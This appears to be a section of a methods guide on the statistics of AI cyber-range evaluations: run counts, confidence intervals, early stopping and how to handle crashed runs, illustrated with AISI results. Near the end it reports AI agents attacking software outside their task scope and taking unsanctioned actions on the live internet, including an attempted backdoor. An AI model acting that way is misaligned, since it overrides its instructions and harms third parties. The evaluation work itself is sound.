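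If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one success, that probability must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number.

| True success rate | Runs for a 95% chance of a success | Chance that ten runs all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 3% |
| 10% | 29 | 35% |
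| 5% | 59 | 60% |
| 1% | 299 | 90% |

If a model succeeds in 5% of runs, ten runs will more often produce no successes than at least one. A 5% success rate still matters if an attacker can try many targets, so the evaluator should decide before the trial what success rate is worth detecting.

The formula assumes p is the same on every build. If half of all builds are unsolvable, 29 runs on a single randomly chosen build have at most a 50% chance of producing a success.

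The budget for each run also affects the total cost. AISI describes Irregular's proposed measure, *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI expects this figure to fall as the budget per run grows, then rise once the extra tokens only prolong runs that have already gone wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds 5% of the time with $50 per run and 20% of the time with $150. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the evaluator would need 59 of the $50 runs, at a total of $2,950, or 14 of the $150 runs, at a total of $2,100.

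### Telling two models apart

The older checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs, and the newer one in 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the checkpoints were equally good. In that case, every way of placing the nine successes among the 20 runs would be equally likely. The older checkpoint gets three or fewer successes in 31,060 of the 167,960 ways, a probability of 0.185. A gap at least this large in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.37.

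AISI presents the newer checkpoint as an example of a notable capability jump without a new model release. The counts on "The Last Ones" are too small to establish that. The newer checkpoint was also the first to complete "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, which makes an improvement more plausible. But even if the older checkpoint had failed all ten attempts there, the difference would have a p-value of 0.21.

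A p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the checkpoints are equal either. If the true success rates were 0.3 and 0.6, Fisher's test on ten runs per checkpoint would find a significant difference at the 5% level only 12% of the time. This probability of detecting a real difference is the test's *power*. Since the older checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, the newer one would have needed to succeed in at least 9 of 10 for the difference to be significant.

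The usual formula for the number of runs per model, with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, is

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates and p̄ is their average. For rates of 0.3 and 0.6 it gives 42 runs per model. Fisher's test is more cautious than the approximation behind this formula and needs about 49. Smaller differences cost much more: separating 0.3 from 0.5 takes 93 runs per model, and separating 0.3 from 0.4 takes 356.

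These figures also assume independent runs. If each model gets five runs on each of its own builds, and the ICC is 0.52 as in the earlier worked example, the design effect raises 42 runs to about 130. Giving both models the same builds removes the part of this increase that comes from some builds being harder than others for both models.

With one run per model on each build, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for agents that attempt the same tasks. The test uses only the builds where one model succeeds and the other fails. Pairing the runs by build would not have settled the Mythos comparison. In the most favourable case, the newer checkpoint would have succeeded wherever the older one did and on three more builds, giving a p-value of 0.25 in an exact version of the test. To reach significance at the 5% level, the models' results must differ on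 at least six builds, with the same model succeeding each time.

Jarmak recommends setting the target difference in advance, at the smallest improvement that would change a decision. Otherwise, evaluators can be tempted to treat whatever gap appears as the one that matters. In one of Jarmak's tests, a coding-agent configuration led another by 0.054 after a single run, largely because of one task. After three runs of each, the lead was 0.0035 (95% interval −0.0005 to 0.0074), and the difference on that task was zero.

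### What the number of steps can add

A count of full chains treats a run that stops at step 31 the same as one that stops at step 3. Comparing the mean number of completed steps uses more of the information. If both models' step counts have standard deviation σ and the true means differ by Δ, the number of runs per model for 80% power is roughly

n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·(σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7·(σ/Δ)²

On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview averaged six steps more than Opus 4.6. AISI charts the minimum and maximum across runs but gives no standard deviation. The published results imply that Mythos Preview's is at least about 7, which is what it would be if all seven incomplete runs had stopped at the same point, around step 18. Detecting a six-step gap takes about 22 runs per model if the standard deviation is 7 for both, and about 44 if it is 10.

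Comparing models by the average number of steps they complete, rather than by how often they complete the full chain, helps most when full chains are rare. Separating full-chain rates of 2% and 5% would take almost 600 runs per model, but the same two models might differ by several steps on average, which could take fewer runs to detect.

Evidence from other fields also favours finer scores. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which compares control programs for robots, found that stopping a comparison early saved trials whether the scores measured partial progress or only success or failure. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested optstop, an AISI program that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough. Optstop removed 95% of the planned trials on average with continuous scores and 73% with pass-or-fail scores. But the continuous scores were grades for writing, and the pass-or-fail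 scores came from mathematics and knowledge questions, so the tasks may explain part of the difference.

The mean number of steps completed can replace the full-chain rate only under further assumptions. It gives every step equal weight, so six easy reconnaissance steps count as much as the last six before takeover. An agent that completes six more early steps may be no closer to finishing if a later step still stops it every time. The steps within a run are also not separate observations, since an agent stuck at step 8 of a 32-step attack may never attempt the next 24. Ten runs of that attack therefore have a sample size of ten, even though they involve 320 steps.

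### Dividing a budget between builds and runs

For a claim about builds in general, the evaluator has to decide how many runs to make on each build. Write σ_b² for the between-build variance and σ_w² for the within-build variance. For B builds with m runs on each, the earlier formula for the variance of the success rate becomes

V = σ_b²/B + σ_w²/(Bm)

If preparing a build costs c_b and a run costs c_r, the total cost is C = B(c_b + m·c_r). Solving this for B and substituting it into the variance gives

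V = (c_b + m·c_r)(σ_b² + σ_w²/m) / C

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on m. One, m·c_r·σ_b², grows with m because money spent on extra runs can't pay for builds. The other, c_b·σ_w²/m, shrinks because extra runs average out the noise on each build. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

m = √[(c_b / c_r) × (σ_w² / σ_b²)]

This formula does not include the total budget, so a larger budget should go toward more builds, with the same number of runs on each.

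The variances in the earlier worked example were 0.135 between builds and 0.125 within them. If a run costs $200 and a build costs $1,800 to deploy and check, then m = √(9 × 0.93) = 2.9, or three runs per build. The table compares designs for a budget of $24,000.

| Runs per build | Builds | Total runs | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | $24,000 | 0.147 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | $24,000 | 0.133 |
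| 5 | 8 | 40 | $22,400 | 0.141 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | $22,800 | 0.157 |
| 111 | 1 | 111 | $24,000 | 0.369 |

The result changes little between one and five runs per build, so the evaluator can choose sensibly without precise variances. The ICC in this example could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.21, where the optimum is about six runs per build, to 0.84, where it is about one. At any of these values, putting all the runs on one build is a serious mistake unless the claim is only about that build.

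If the builds are nearly alike, with a between-build variance of 0.01 and a within-build variance of 0.20, the optimum at the same prices rises to 13 runs per build. If deployment is automatic and a build costs no more than a run, the optimum in the main example falls to one run per build. The evaluator should still run some builds at least twice to measure how much runs on the same build differ.

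Mustahsan and colleagues start from the same variance formula but count only runs, so they always advise testing as many tasks as possible. They calculate that, with 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. Adding a benchmark question takes almost no work, but building a new network of many machines may take days, so the calculation should include build time.

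### Published recommendations

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times an evaluator must run each coding agent to detect an improvement with 80% power at the 5% significance level. They used the smallest, median and largest standard deviations from their experiments on SWE-bench Verified.

| Improvement in score | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
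| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a stricter 1% level, the nine runs for a 2-point improvement become 14.

Nine runs on a cyber range are too few to detect a small improvement. Each run in this table is a pass through 500 tasks, so nine runs contain 4,500 attempts. On a single range with a success rate of 0.3, the standard deviation of one run is √0.21, or 46 points rather than 1.5. By the same formula, the evaluator would need about 8,200 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement.

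Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 trials per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because their ICC estimates stopped changing at about those numbers. Much of the change occurred because their ICC formula lacked a correction, so a corrected estimate might stabilize with fewer trials.

An evaluator can also use their numbers to decide how often to repeat each question when there are already dozens of questions. They suggest a standard error of no more than 0.03 for the ICC. With five runs per build and an ICC of 0.52, a standard approximation shows that this requires about 240 builds. With only eight builds, no number of repeats would achieve that precision.

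A benchmark with hundreds of tasks also averages over many kinds of difficulty, while one or two ranges offer only a few routes and obstacles. Even hundreds of runs on "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower" would measure performance on only those two networks. NIST, the American standards agency, reports a milder version of this problem in its evaluation of the open-weight model Kimi K3. NIST's estimate of the model's overall cyber capability has a wider confidence interval than those of other models because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 exploit-development tasks.

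For the same reason, Pilditch's savings, which came from a test with about 200 items and ten repeats of each, don't transfer to a range. The default target in optstop is a 97% interval less than 5 percentage points wide. On one range with a success rate of 0.3, that would take about 1,600 runs. An interval 40 points wide would take about 25, which is closer to a practical number for a range trial.

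### Stopping a trial early

An evaluator can save many runs by stopping when the answer seems clear, but only if the stopping rule is part of the plan. Repeatedly applying an ordinary test as results arrive and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms. With a normally distributed measure and five equally spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

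The *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed for quality control, allows a check after every run. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, adapts it to AI agents. Suppose the evaluator wants to distinguish a success rate of 0.05 or less from one of 0.30 or more. After s successes and f failures, the evaluator calculates the logarithm of how much better 0.30 explains the results than 0.05:

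Λ = s·ln(0.30/0.05) + f·ln(0.70/0.95) = 1.79s − 0.305f

To limit the chance of wrongly concluding "high" to 5% and of wrongly concluding "low" to 10%, the trial stops when Λ reaches ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 or falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25. In terms of runs, the rule is:

- Conclude "high" if the second success comes by run 4, the third by run 11 or the fourth by run 18.
- Conclude "low" after 8 runs with no success, 15 with one, 22 with two or 28 with three.
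- Otherwise continue.

A fixed-length trial with the same error limits needs 16 runs, and the verdict is "high" if three or more succeed. The sequential rule takes about 9 runs on average if the true rate is 0.30 and about 11 if it is 0.05. Some sequential trials take many more runs, so the evaluator should set a maximum and report "inconclusive" on reaching it. Bhardwaj also includes this third verdict. The expected run counts in Bhardwaj's example need care because the example gives 34 runs for an agent whose success rate has dropped from 0.90 to 0.80, while the accompanying formula gives about 54.

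The rule assumes independent runs with a constant success rate. If runs are made in parallel, counting them as they finish will also put too many successes in the early results, because a successful run may finish in hours while a failed one continues to the end of its budget. The evaluator can avoid this by counting runs in the order they started.

Comparisons of two models can also stop early. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes a way to do this for robot policies, where trials are also slow and expensive. Before testing, the evaluator sets the acceptable false-alarm rate and the maximum number of trials. After each trial of both policies, the evaluator continues, concludes that they differ, or stops without finding a difference. An evaluator running intrusion trials could use the same procedure, alternating two models on the same builds.

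Early stopping also distorts the estimated success rate. The most tempting rule on a range is to stop at the first full-chain success. If that comes on run N, the obvious estimate is 1/N, but its average over many such trials is

−p·ln(p) / (1 − p)

If trials stop at the first success and the success rate is estimated as successes divided by trials, a true rate of 0.05 gives an average estimate of 0.158, about three times too high. An early success gives a high estimate and ends the trials before later failures can lower it.

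The correction is to leave out the final run, which is always a success under this rule. If the evaluator plans to stop at the rth success, with r at least 2, and reaches it on run N, then (r − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the success rate. When the third success arrives on run 24, the corrected estimate is 2/23 = 0.087 instead of 3/24 = 0.125. The correction is useless after a single success, because it gives zero for every N above 1. An evaluator who has already stopped after one success can make a fixed number of new runs and estimate the rate from those alone. For example, if a success on run 7 ends the search and ten further runs produce one more, the estimate is 1/10 rather than the pooled 2/17.

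The sequential test has the same problem, because two successes in the first two runs would end the trial with an observed rate of 100%. Its error limits apply to the choice between "high" and "low", and the raw success rate at the end should not be used as an estimate of p.

Pilditch argues that Bayesian estimates avoid the issue. They combine the data with a *prior*, a distribution describing which success rates were plausible beforehand, and the calculation does not depend on why the evaluator stopped. This holds if the evaluator fixes the prior in advance, but with so few runs the prior strongly affects the answer. After a first success on run 7, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.22, which is higher than the raw rate of 0.14. As a safeguard for rare successes, Optstop makes the interval five times wider before deciding whether to stop when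 the estimated rate is below 1%. A range where the agent succeeds 5% of the time would not normally trigger this safeguard, so the evaluator would have to raise the threshold or set a minimum number of runs, such as the 59 needed to see a success at that rate.

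## Confidence intervals for rare full-chain successes

An agent that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs has an observed success rate of 30%, but its true rate could be much lower or higher. A *95% confidence interval* is a range of plausible values for the true rate. If the whole trial were repeated many times, the method used to calculate the interval should produce ranges that contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The share that actually contain it is the method's *coverage*. The most common method has poor coverage with ten runs, and when all ten succeed or all ten fail, it gives a single value instead of a range.

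### Why the usual interval fails

With c successes in n runs and an observed rate p̂ = c/n, the usual interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution. For 3 successes in 10 runs, it gives 2% to 58%, which looks reasonable. For 1 in 10 it gives −9% to 29%, although a success rate can't be negative. For 0 in 10 the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that the agent can never succeed. A perfect record has the same problem. After 12 successes in 12 runs, the formula would put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on "Zero Energy" at exactly 100%.

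The formula fails because it estimates the standard error from the observed rate. If the true rate is 5%, there is a 60% chance that all ten runs fail, in which case the interval contains only zero. The table gives the exact coverage of this 95% interval and three others, described below, for ten independent runs.

| True success rate | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
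| 5% | 40% | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| 30% | 84% | 92% | 99% | 92% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, used simulation to measure coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 observations. The normal interval's coverage was below its stated level at every size. Even with 100 observations, its 95% version contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval came close to their stated levels at all four sizes, while the Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

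Only about a tenth of the simulated success rates were below 10%, so we can learn little about rare successes from these averages. The exact figures in the table show that the normal interval does much worse when successes are rare.

The *bootstrap* also performed poorly in the simulations. It draws new datasets from the observed results, with replacement, and sets the interval from the spread of their averages. If all ten trials fail, every new dataset also contains ten failures, so the interval collapses to zero, as the normal interval does.

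Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached a similar conclusion about the bootstrap from separate simulations and warns against using it for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The accompanying program, evalstats, chooses an interval method based on the type and amount of data, and aims for coverage slightly above 95%. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so an evaluator with ten runs, or with eight builds entered as items, would get none. Arawjo describes this cutoff as only loosely informed by the simulations. Ten runs still provide information, and the Clopper-Pearson interval has guaranteed coverage for any number of independent runs.

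### Three intervals for ten runs

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* comes directly from the binomial distribution. For c observed successes, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the success rate at which the probability of c or more successes is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which the probability of c or fewer is 2.5%. For 3 successes in 10 trials, the limits are 6.7% and 65.2%. For none in 10, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit solves (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, which gives 30.8%. Coverage is at least 95% at any true rate and usually higher, so the interval is often wider than necessary.

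The *Wilson interval* keeps the normal approximation but calculates the error from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed rate. It contains every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving this for p gives the limits

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

After ten failures in ten trials, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate extends from 0% to 27.8%. A true rate of 20% falls inside the interval because the margin of error calculated from that rate is about 25 percentage points, which is larger than the 20-point gap between it and the observed rate of zero.

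The *Jeffreys interval* is Bayesian. It starts from a Beta(½, ½) prior, which gives somewhat more weight to rates near 0 and 1, and updates it to Beta(c + ½, n − c + ½). The limits are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of that distribution, except that evaluators set the lower limit to zero after no successes and the upper limit to one after no failures. Unlike a confidence interval, a 95% Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior and the data.

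| Successes in 10 | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 27.8% | 0% to 30.8% | 0% to 21.7% |
| 1 | −8.6% to 28.6% | 1.8% to 40.4% | 0.3% to 44.5% | 1.1% to 38.1% |
| 3 | 1.6% to 58.4% | 10.8% to 60.3% | 6.7% to 65.2% | 9.3% to 60.6% |
| 6 | 29.6% to 90.4% | 31.3% to 83.2% | 26.2% to 87.8% | 30.4% to 84.7% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely before the trials. The choice of prior matters most when successes are rare. For 3 successes in 10 trials, the uniform prior gives an interval of 11% to 61%, close to the other methods. For 0 in 10, its upper limit is 28.5%, compared with 21.7% for the Jeffreys prior.

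The Wilson interval can also miss the true rate too often when successes are rare. If the true rate is just below 1.8%, at least one of ten runs succeeds about 16% of the time, and even one success puts the interval's lower limit at 1.8%, above the true rate. Coverage therefore drops to about 83%. The Clopper-Pearson interval is safer for a claim that depends on the lower limit after one success, such as "this agent succeeds at least 1% of the time". Its lower limit of 0.3% would not support that claim.

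After ten failures in ten trials, the evaluator may only want to know how high the success rate p could be. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p that satisfies (1 − p)^10 = 0.05, which is 25.9%. Lowering that limit to 5% requires 59 trials, all failures.

Two models can differ significantly even when their separate confidence intervals overlap, so the overlap check that evaluators often use can miss a real difference. On "The Last Ones", the Wilson intervals for the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview overlap widely, at 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%. Bowyer and colleagues suggest drawing many values from the Bayesian posterior for each model's success rate and looking at the differences. With uniform priors, the newer checkpoint has about a 90% probability of having the higher success rate. The 95% interval for its advantage runs from roughly −10 to +60 percentage points, so these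 ten runs per checkpoint are compatible with anything from a slight decline to a large improvement.

### An interval for five attempts

If attempts are independent and have the same success probability p, pass@5 is 1 − (1 − p)^5. Because this increases with p, the evaluator can apply the formula to each limit of an interval for p to get an interval for pass@5.

| Successes in 10 | Clopper-Pearson interval for p | Interval for pass@5 |
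|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 30.8% | 0% to 84.2% |
| 1 | 0.3% to 44.5% | 1.3% to 94.7% |
| 3 | 6.7% to 65.2% | 29.2% to 99.5% |
| 6 | 26.2% to 87.8% | 78.2% to almost 100% |

If an agent fails all ten trials, its unbiased pass@5 estimate is zero. The estimate needs a confidence interval because ten failures cannot rule out an 84% chance of at least one success in five attempts.

The conversion to pass@5 is valid for repeated attempts on one fixed build, provided each reset restores it fully. It can fail for five attempts on a build drawn at random, because retrying doesn't help if each build is solved either on every attempt or on none. If the ten runs used ten separate builds, 3 successes therefore support only an interval from 6.7% to 99.5% for pass@5 on a new build. The lower limit allows for builds that are always or never solved, and the upper limit allows for identical builds.

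More runs per build remove this uncertainty about how builds differ. In the earlier example of five runs on each of eight builds, with 16 successes in 40 runs, the agent succeeded at least once on five builds. Pass@5 measures whether the agent succeeds at least once in five runs, so each build gives one independent yes-or-no result. The evaluator can therefore apply the Clopper-Pearson method to 5 of 8, which gives an interval of 24% to 91%. Converting a pooled interval from the 40 runs would have given 78% to 98%, which is too high and far too narrow.

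### Runs that share a build

All the intervals above assume independent runs. The Wilson interval for 16 successes in 40 runs, ignoring which build each run used, is 26% to 55%, which is too narrow for a claim about builds in general.

A simple correction treats each build as one observation, which gives the standard error of 0.141 calculated earlier. Because eight observations give an uncertain estimate of the standard error, the evaluator should replace the multiplier 1.96 with 2.36, from the t distribution with seven degrees of freedom. The interval is 0.4 ± 0.33, or about 7% to 73%.

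| Method for 16 successes in 40 runs on 8 builds | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Wilson, ignoring builds | 26% to 55% |
| Clustered standard error with multiplier 1.96 | 14% to 66% |
| Wilson with the effective sample size of 13 | 19% to 66% |
| Build means with the t distribution | 7% to 73% |
| Beta-binomial model | 18% to 65% |

A *clustered standard error* adjusts the usual formula for correlation within groups. For groups of equal size, it sums the squared differences between each build's successes and the number expected from the overall rate, which is two here. The sum is 28, so the standard error is √28/40 = 0.132. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on clustered standard errors still contained the true value too rarely when data were scarce. The version calculated here lacks two corrections used in the build-means interval: the larger multiplier, and division by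 seven instead of eight when estimating the variance.

The effective sample size calculation treats the ICC of 0.52 as known, but with only eight builds, that estimate is very uncertain. If the ICC were 0.84, near the top of its plausible range, the same method would give a confidence interval of 16% to 70%.

The build-means interval may be too wide at its lower end, because it assumes that the builds' rates would vary just as much if the true average were 7%. With an average that low, nearly all builds would have rates close to zero, so the rates couldn't vary as much. An evaluator can accept the extra width to keep the method simple, or model how the builds vary.

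For a claim about only these eight builds, the interval shrinks to about 29% to 51%. This is still somewhat too narrow, because the estimated variation is zero on the four builds where all five runs ended alike. The usual interval has the same fault on a larger scale.

### Beta-binomial and hierarchical models

The *beta-binomial model* assumes that the builds' success probabilities follow a beta distribution with mean θ and a second parameter, d, that controls how closely they cluster around the mean:

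p_b ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

A large d means that builds are nearly alike, and the ICC equals 1/(1 + d). The number of successes on each build follows a binomial distribution with that build's success probability. Bowyer and colleagues fit the model by drawing thousands of pairs of θ and d from the prior, weighting each pair by how well it fits the data, and taking the interval for θ from the weighted sample. In their simulations of grouped data, this was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. However, they had generated the data from the same model, which favoured this method.

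Their prior treats all values of θ as equally likely and gives d an exponential distribution with mean 1. The prior on d implies large differences between groups, which in their simulations were sets of questions about a shared passage of text. It puts a 63% probability on an ICC above 0.5 and only about 1 in 8,000 on an ICC below 0.1. An evaluator who deploys every build from the same template might well expect an ICC below 0.1, so adopting this prior without thought would be a mistake.

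With 16 successes in 40 runs, the choice of prior has little effect because the eight success rates already show that the builds differ. The prior from Bowyer and colleagues gives an interval of about 18% to 65%, and a prior that treats every ICC between 0 and 1 as equally likely gives about 18% to 64%.

The prior on d matters far more when the agent never succeeds, because forty failures on eight builds give almost no information about how the builds differ. If all the builds are identical, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for 0 of 40 is 8.8%. If each build is either always or never solvable, the attempts provide only eight independent observations, and the limit for 0 of 8 is 36.9%. A Bayesian upper limit will fall between these two values, depending mostly on the prior. The evaluator should justify that prior with data from similar ranges or report both extremes.

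A *hierarchical Bayesian model* extends the idea to several levels, such as runs within builds and builds within ranges, and can include the effects of scaffold and temperature from the mixed-effects model described earlier. AISI's HiBayES is a framework for such models. A hierarchical model pulls each build's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly where a build has few runs. In the beta-binomial version, with θ = 0.4 and an ICC of 0.52, the estimated success rate is 6% instead of zero for a build with 0 successes in 5 runs, and 91% for one with 5 of 5.

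Each additional level requires another prior on how much results vary. If a trial covers only two ranges, the data contain little information about the variation between ranges, so the width of an interval for ranges in general depends almost entirely on the prior. Refitting the model with a narrower and a wider prior would show this dependence.

### Broken runs

Suppose three of ten runs succeed, five fail, and two end early because the range crashes. The evaluator can count the two interrupted runs in several ways.

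| Treatment of the two crashed runs | Result | Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 3 of 8 | 8.5% to 75.5% |
| Count them as failures | 3 of 10 | 6.7% to 65.2% |
| Allow every possible outcome | 3 to 5 of 10 | 6.7% to 81.3% |

Excluding the crashed runs is valid only if the crashes were unrelated to how the runs would have ended. The interval in the last row doesn't depend on that assumption, because it combines the lower limit for 3 successes in 10 runs, in case both crashed runs would have failed, with the upper limit for 5 successes in 10, in case both would have succeeded.

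Crashes can be related to the outcome even if the agent did nothing to cause them, because longer runs are exposed to more faults. Suppose a range has a 2% chance of crashing in each hour, successful runs take 10 hours, and failed runs last until the 40-hour time limit. Then 82% of successful runs would finish without a crash, but only 45% of failed runs would. If the true success rate is 30%, excluding crashed runs raises the observed rate to about 44%. Starting new runs until ten have finished produces the same bias. If failed runs are usually shorter than successful ones because the agent gives up early, excluding crashed runs makes the observed rate too low instead.

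On "Zero Energy", GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, nearly three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's, according to Help Net Security. The only run cut short by an infrastructure fault was one of GPT-6 Astra's, but one fault is too few to show that longer runs are more likely to be interrupted. With 11 successes in 11 completed runs, the treatment of the interrupted run changes the confidence interval only moderately. Excluding it gives an interval from 71.5% to 100%, while counting it as a failure gives 61.5% to 99.8%.

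The evaluator must write the exclusion rule before the first run. Otherwise they may be tempted to search only the logs of failed runs for faults. Suppose minor faults affected two of the seven failures and one of the three successes. Excluding only the affected failures gives a success rate of 3 of 8, or 38%, while excluding every affected run gives 2 of 7, or 29%.

A workable rule might call a run broken only if monitoring outside the range records a failure of the host or its network connection. Whoever applies the rule should examine every run without knowing how far the agent got. A crash that the agent caused by attacking a service should count as part of the result. The rule should also specify how to treat runs that finish despite a fault, and whether a container that runs out of memory, as in Anthropic's infrastructure experiment, counts as a fault of the range or a limit of the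 test.

### How evaluators report uncertainty

AISI plots the average number of steps each model completes on "The Last Ones" and shades the area between the best and worst runs. The caption states this, but a reader could easily mistake the band for a confidence interval. Adding runs tends to widen the band, because it picks up more extreme results, and to narrow a confidence interval. If step counts followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, going from 5 runs to 20 would widen the band from about 2.3σ to 3.7σ on average and narrow a 95% confidence interval for the mean from about 2.5σ to 0.9σ.

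The width of a minimum-to-maximum band can therefore change for reasons unrelated to the model. In AISI's April chart, the number of runs for Claude Opus 4.5 drops from 15 to 5 at larger budgets. If the true spread stayed the same, the band would be about a third narrower there, making the model seem more consistent.

The band from minimum to maximum describes individual runs. If ten runs are independent, the next run will fall inside it 82% of the time, ignoring ties. With five runs, the figure is 67%.

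AISI uses a *hierarchical bootstrap* for its *time horizons*, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. It resamples the tasks, then resamples the runs within each resampled task, and repeats this 1,000 times. The inner band contains the middle 50% of the results and the outer band the middle 95%. This method is much better suited to claims about new tasks than a minimum-to-maximum band, because it includes variation between tasks and between runs.

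The method still has trouble with the longest tasks. AISI has only six that take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at all six, so resampling those attempts cannot produce any failures. The data therefore don't show at what task length the model would start to fail. AISI acknowledges this and shows large upper error bars for both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The same post gives full-chain counts, such as 6 of 10 and 3 of 10, without intervals. Readers can calculate binomial intervals from these counts, but they cannot correct for clustering without knowing how the runs were divided between builds. The counts can also differ between reports. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5 2 successes in 10 on "The Last Ones", while AISI's May post gives 3 in 10 and does not explain the difference. The Clopper-Pearson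 interval for 2 of 10 is 2.5% to 55.6%, so the difference matters little statistically. But AISI may have rescored a run, repeated one or made ten new ones, and each would require a different analysis.

A percentage is harder to use without the number of runs behind it. In September 2026, AISI published results from simulations in which OpenAI models sometimes attacked software outside the scope of their task. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Neither Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) nor Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the number of runs.

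If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits the percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The Wilson intervals would then be 18% to 43% and 2% to 17%. With 480 runs each, GPT-6 Astra's interval would narrow to 25% to 33%. These figures are only illustrative because the models may have had different numbers of runs, and runs that shared a scenario would widen the intervals. Eastern Eye adds that GPT-5.5's zero came from a smaller set of tests, so its upper limit is probably higher than a reader comparing the three percentages would assume.

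The "Zero Energy" results have a similar gap. Mathur and Infosecurity Magazine report that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded but don't say how often it tried. If it failed all of five attempts, the upper confidence limit on its success rate would be 52%. With twelve attempts, the limit would be 26%.

An evaluator must also choose the right unit to count. AISI compared two ranges in 122 runs with seven models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned against treating these as 19 independent breaches, because one Mythos 5 agent carried out most of them in a few connected sequences. An interval that did so would be far too narrow. The number of affected runs, 10 of 122, is a better starting point and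 gives a Wilson interval of 5% to 14%, though this applies only to AISI's mix of models and ranges. The Hacker News calls the 17-to-2 split "a count, not a rate" because AISI's report doesn't establish that the two models faced matching conditions.

### What a report must state

- The claim the interval supports, including the model version, scaffold, budget per run and whether it covers one build or builds in general.
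- The number of successes and attempts on each build, with the reset procedure.
- The interval method and confidence level, along with any priors and the results under alternative ones.
- The planned number of runs and the stopping rule.
- The exclusion rule, the date the evaluator set it, the number of broken runs and the result with those runs included.
- The meaning of any shaded band or error bar, and the number of runs behind it at each point.
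- Any runs added, repeated or rescored since an earlier report.

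## Estimating a rare full chain from partial progress

When an agent almost never completes the full chain, testers can't learn much about how close it comes by counting successes. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on "The Last Ones", and none completed the full chain. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, and the average number of steps completed within 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. But average progress is not the probability of finishing. On *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, checkpoint scores ranged from 23% to 44%, yet agents completed fewer than 4% of the tasks. To estimate the probability of a rare full chain, testers measure how often the agent passes each milestone and multiply the rates.

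### The full chain as a product

If every successful run passes milestones M_1 to M_k in order, then

P(full chain) = P(M_1) × P(M_2 | M_1) × … × P(M_k | M_1, …, M_{k−1})

Each factor is the probability that a run passes a milestone, given that it has passed all earlier ones. "The Last Ones" has nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

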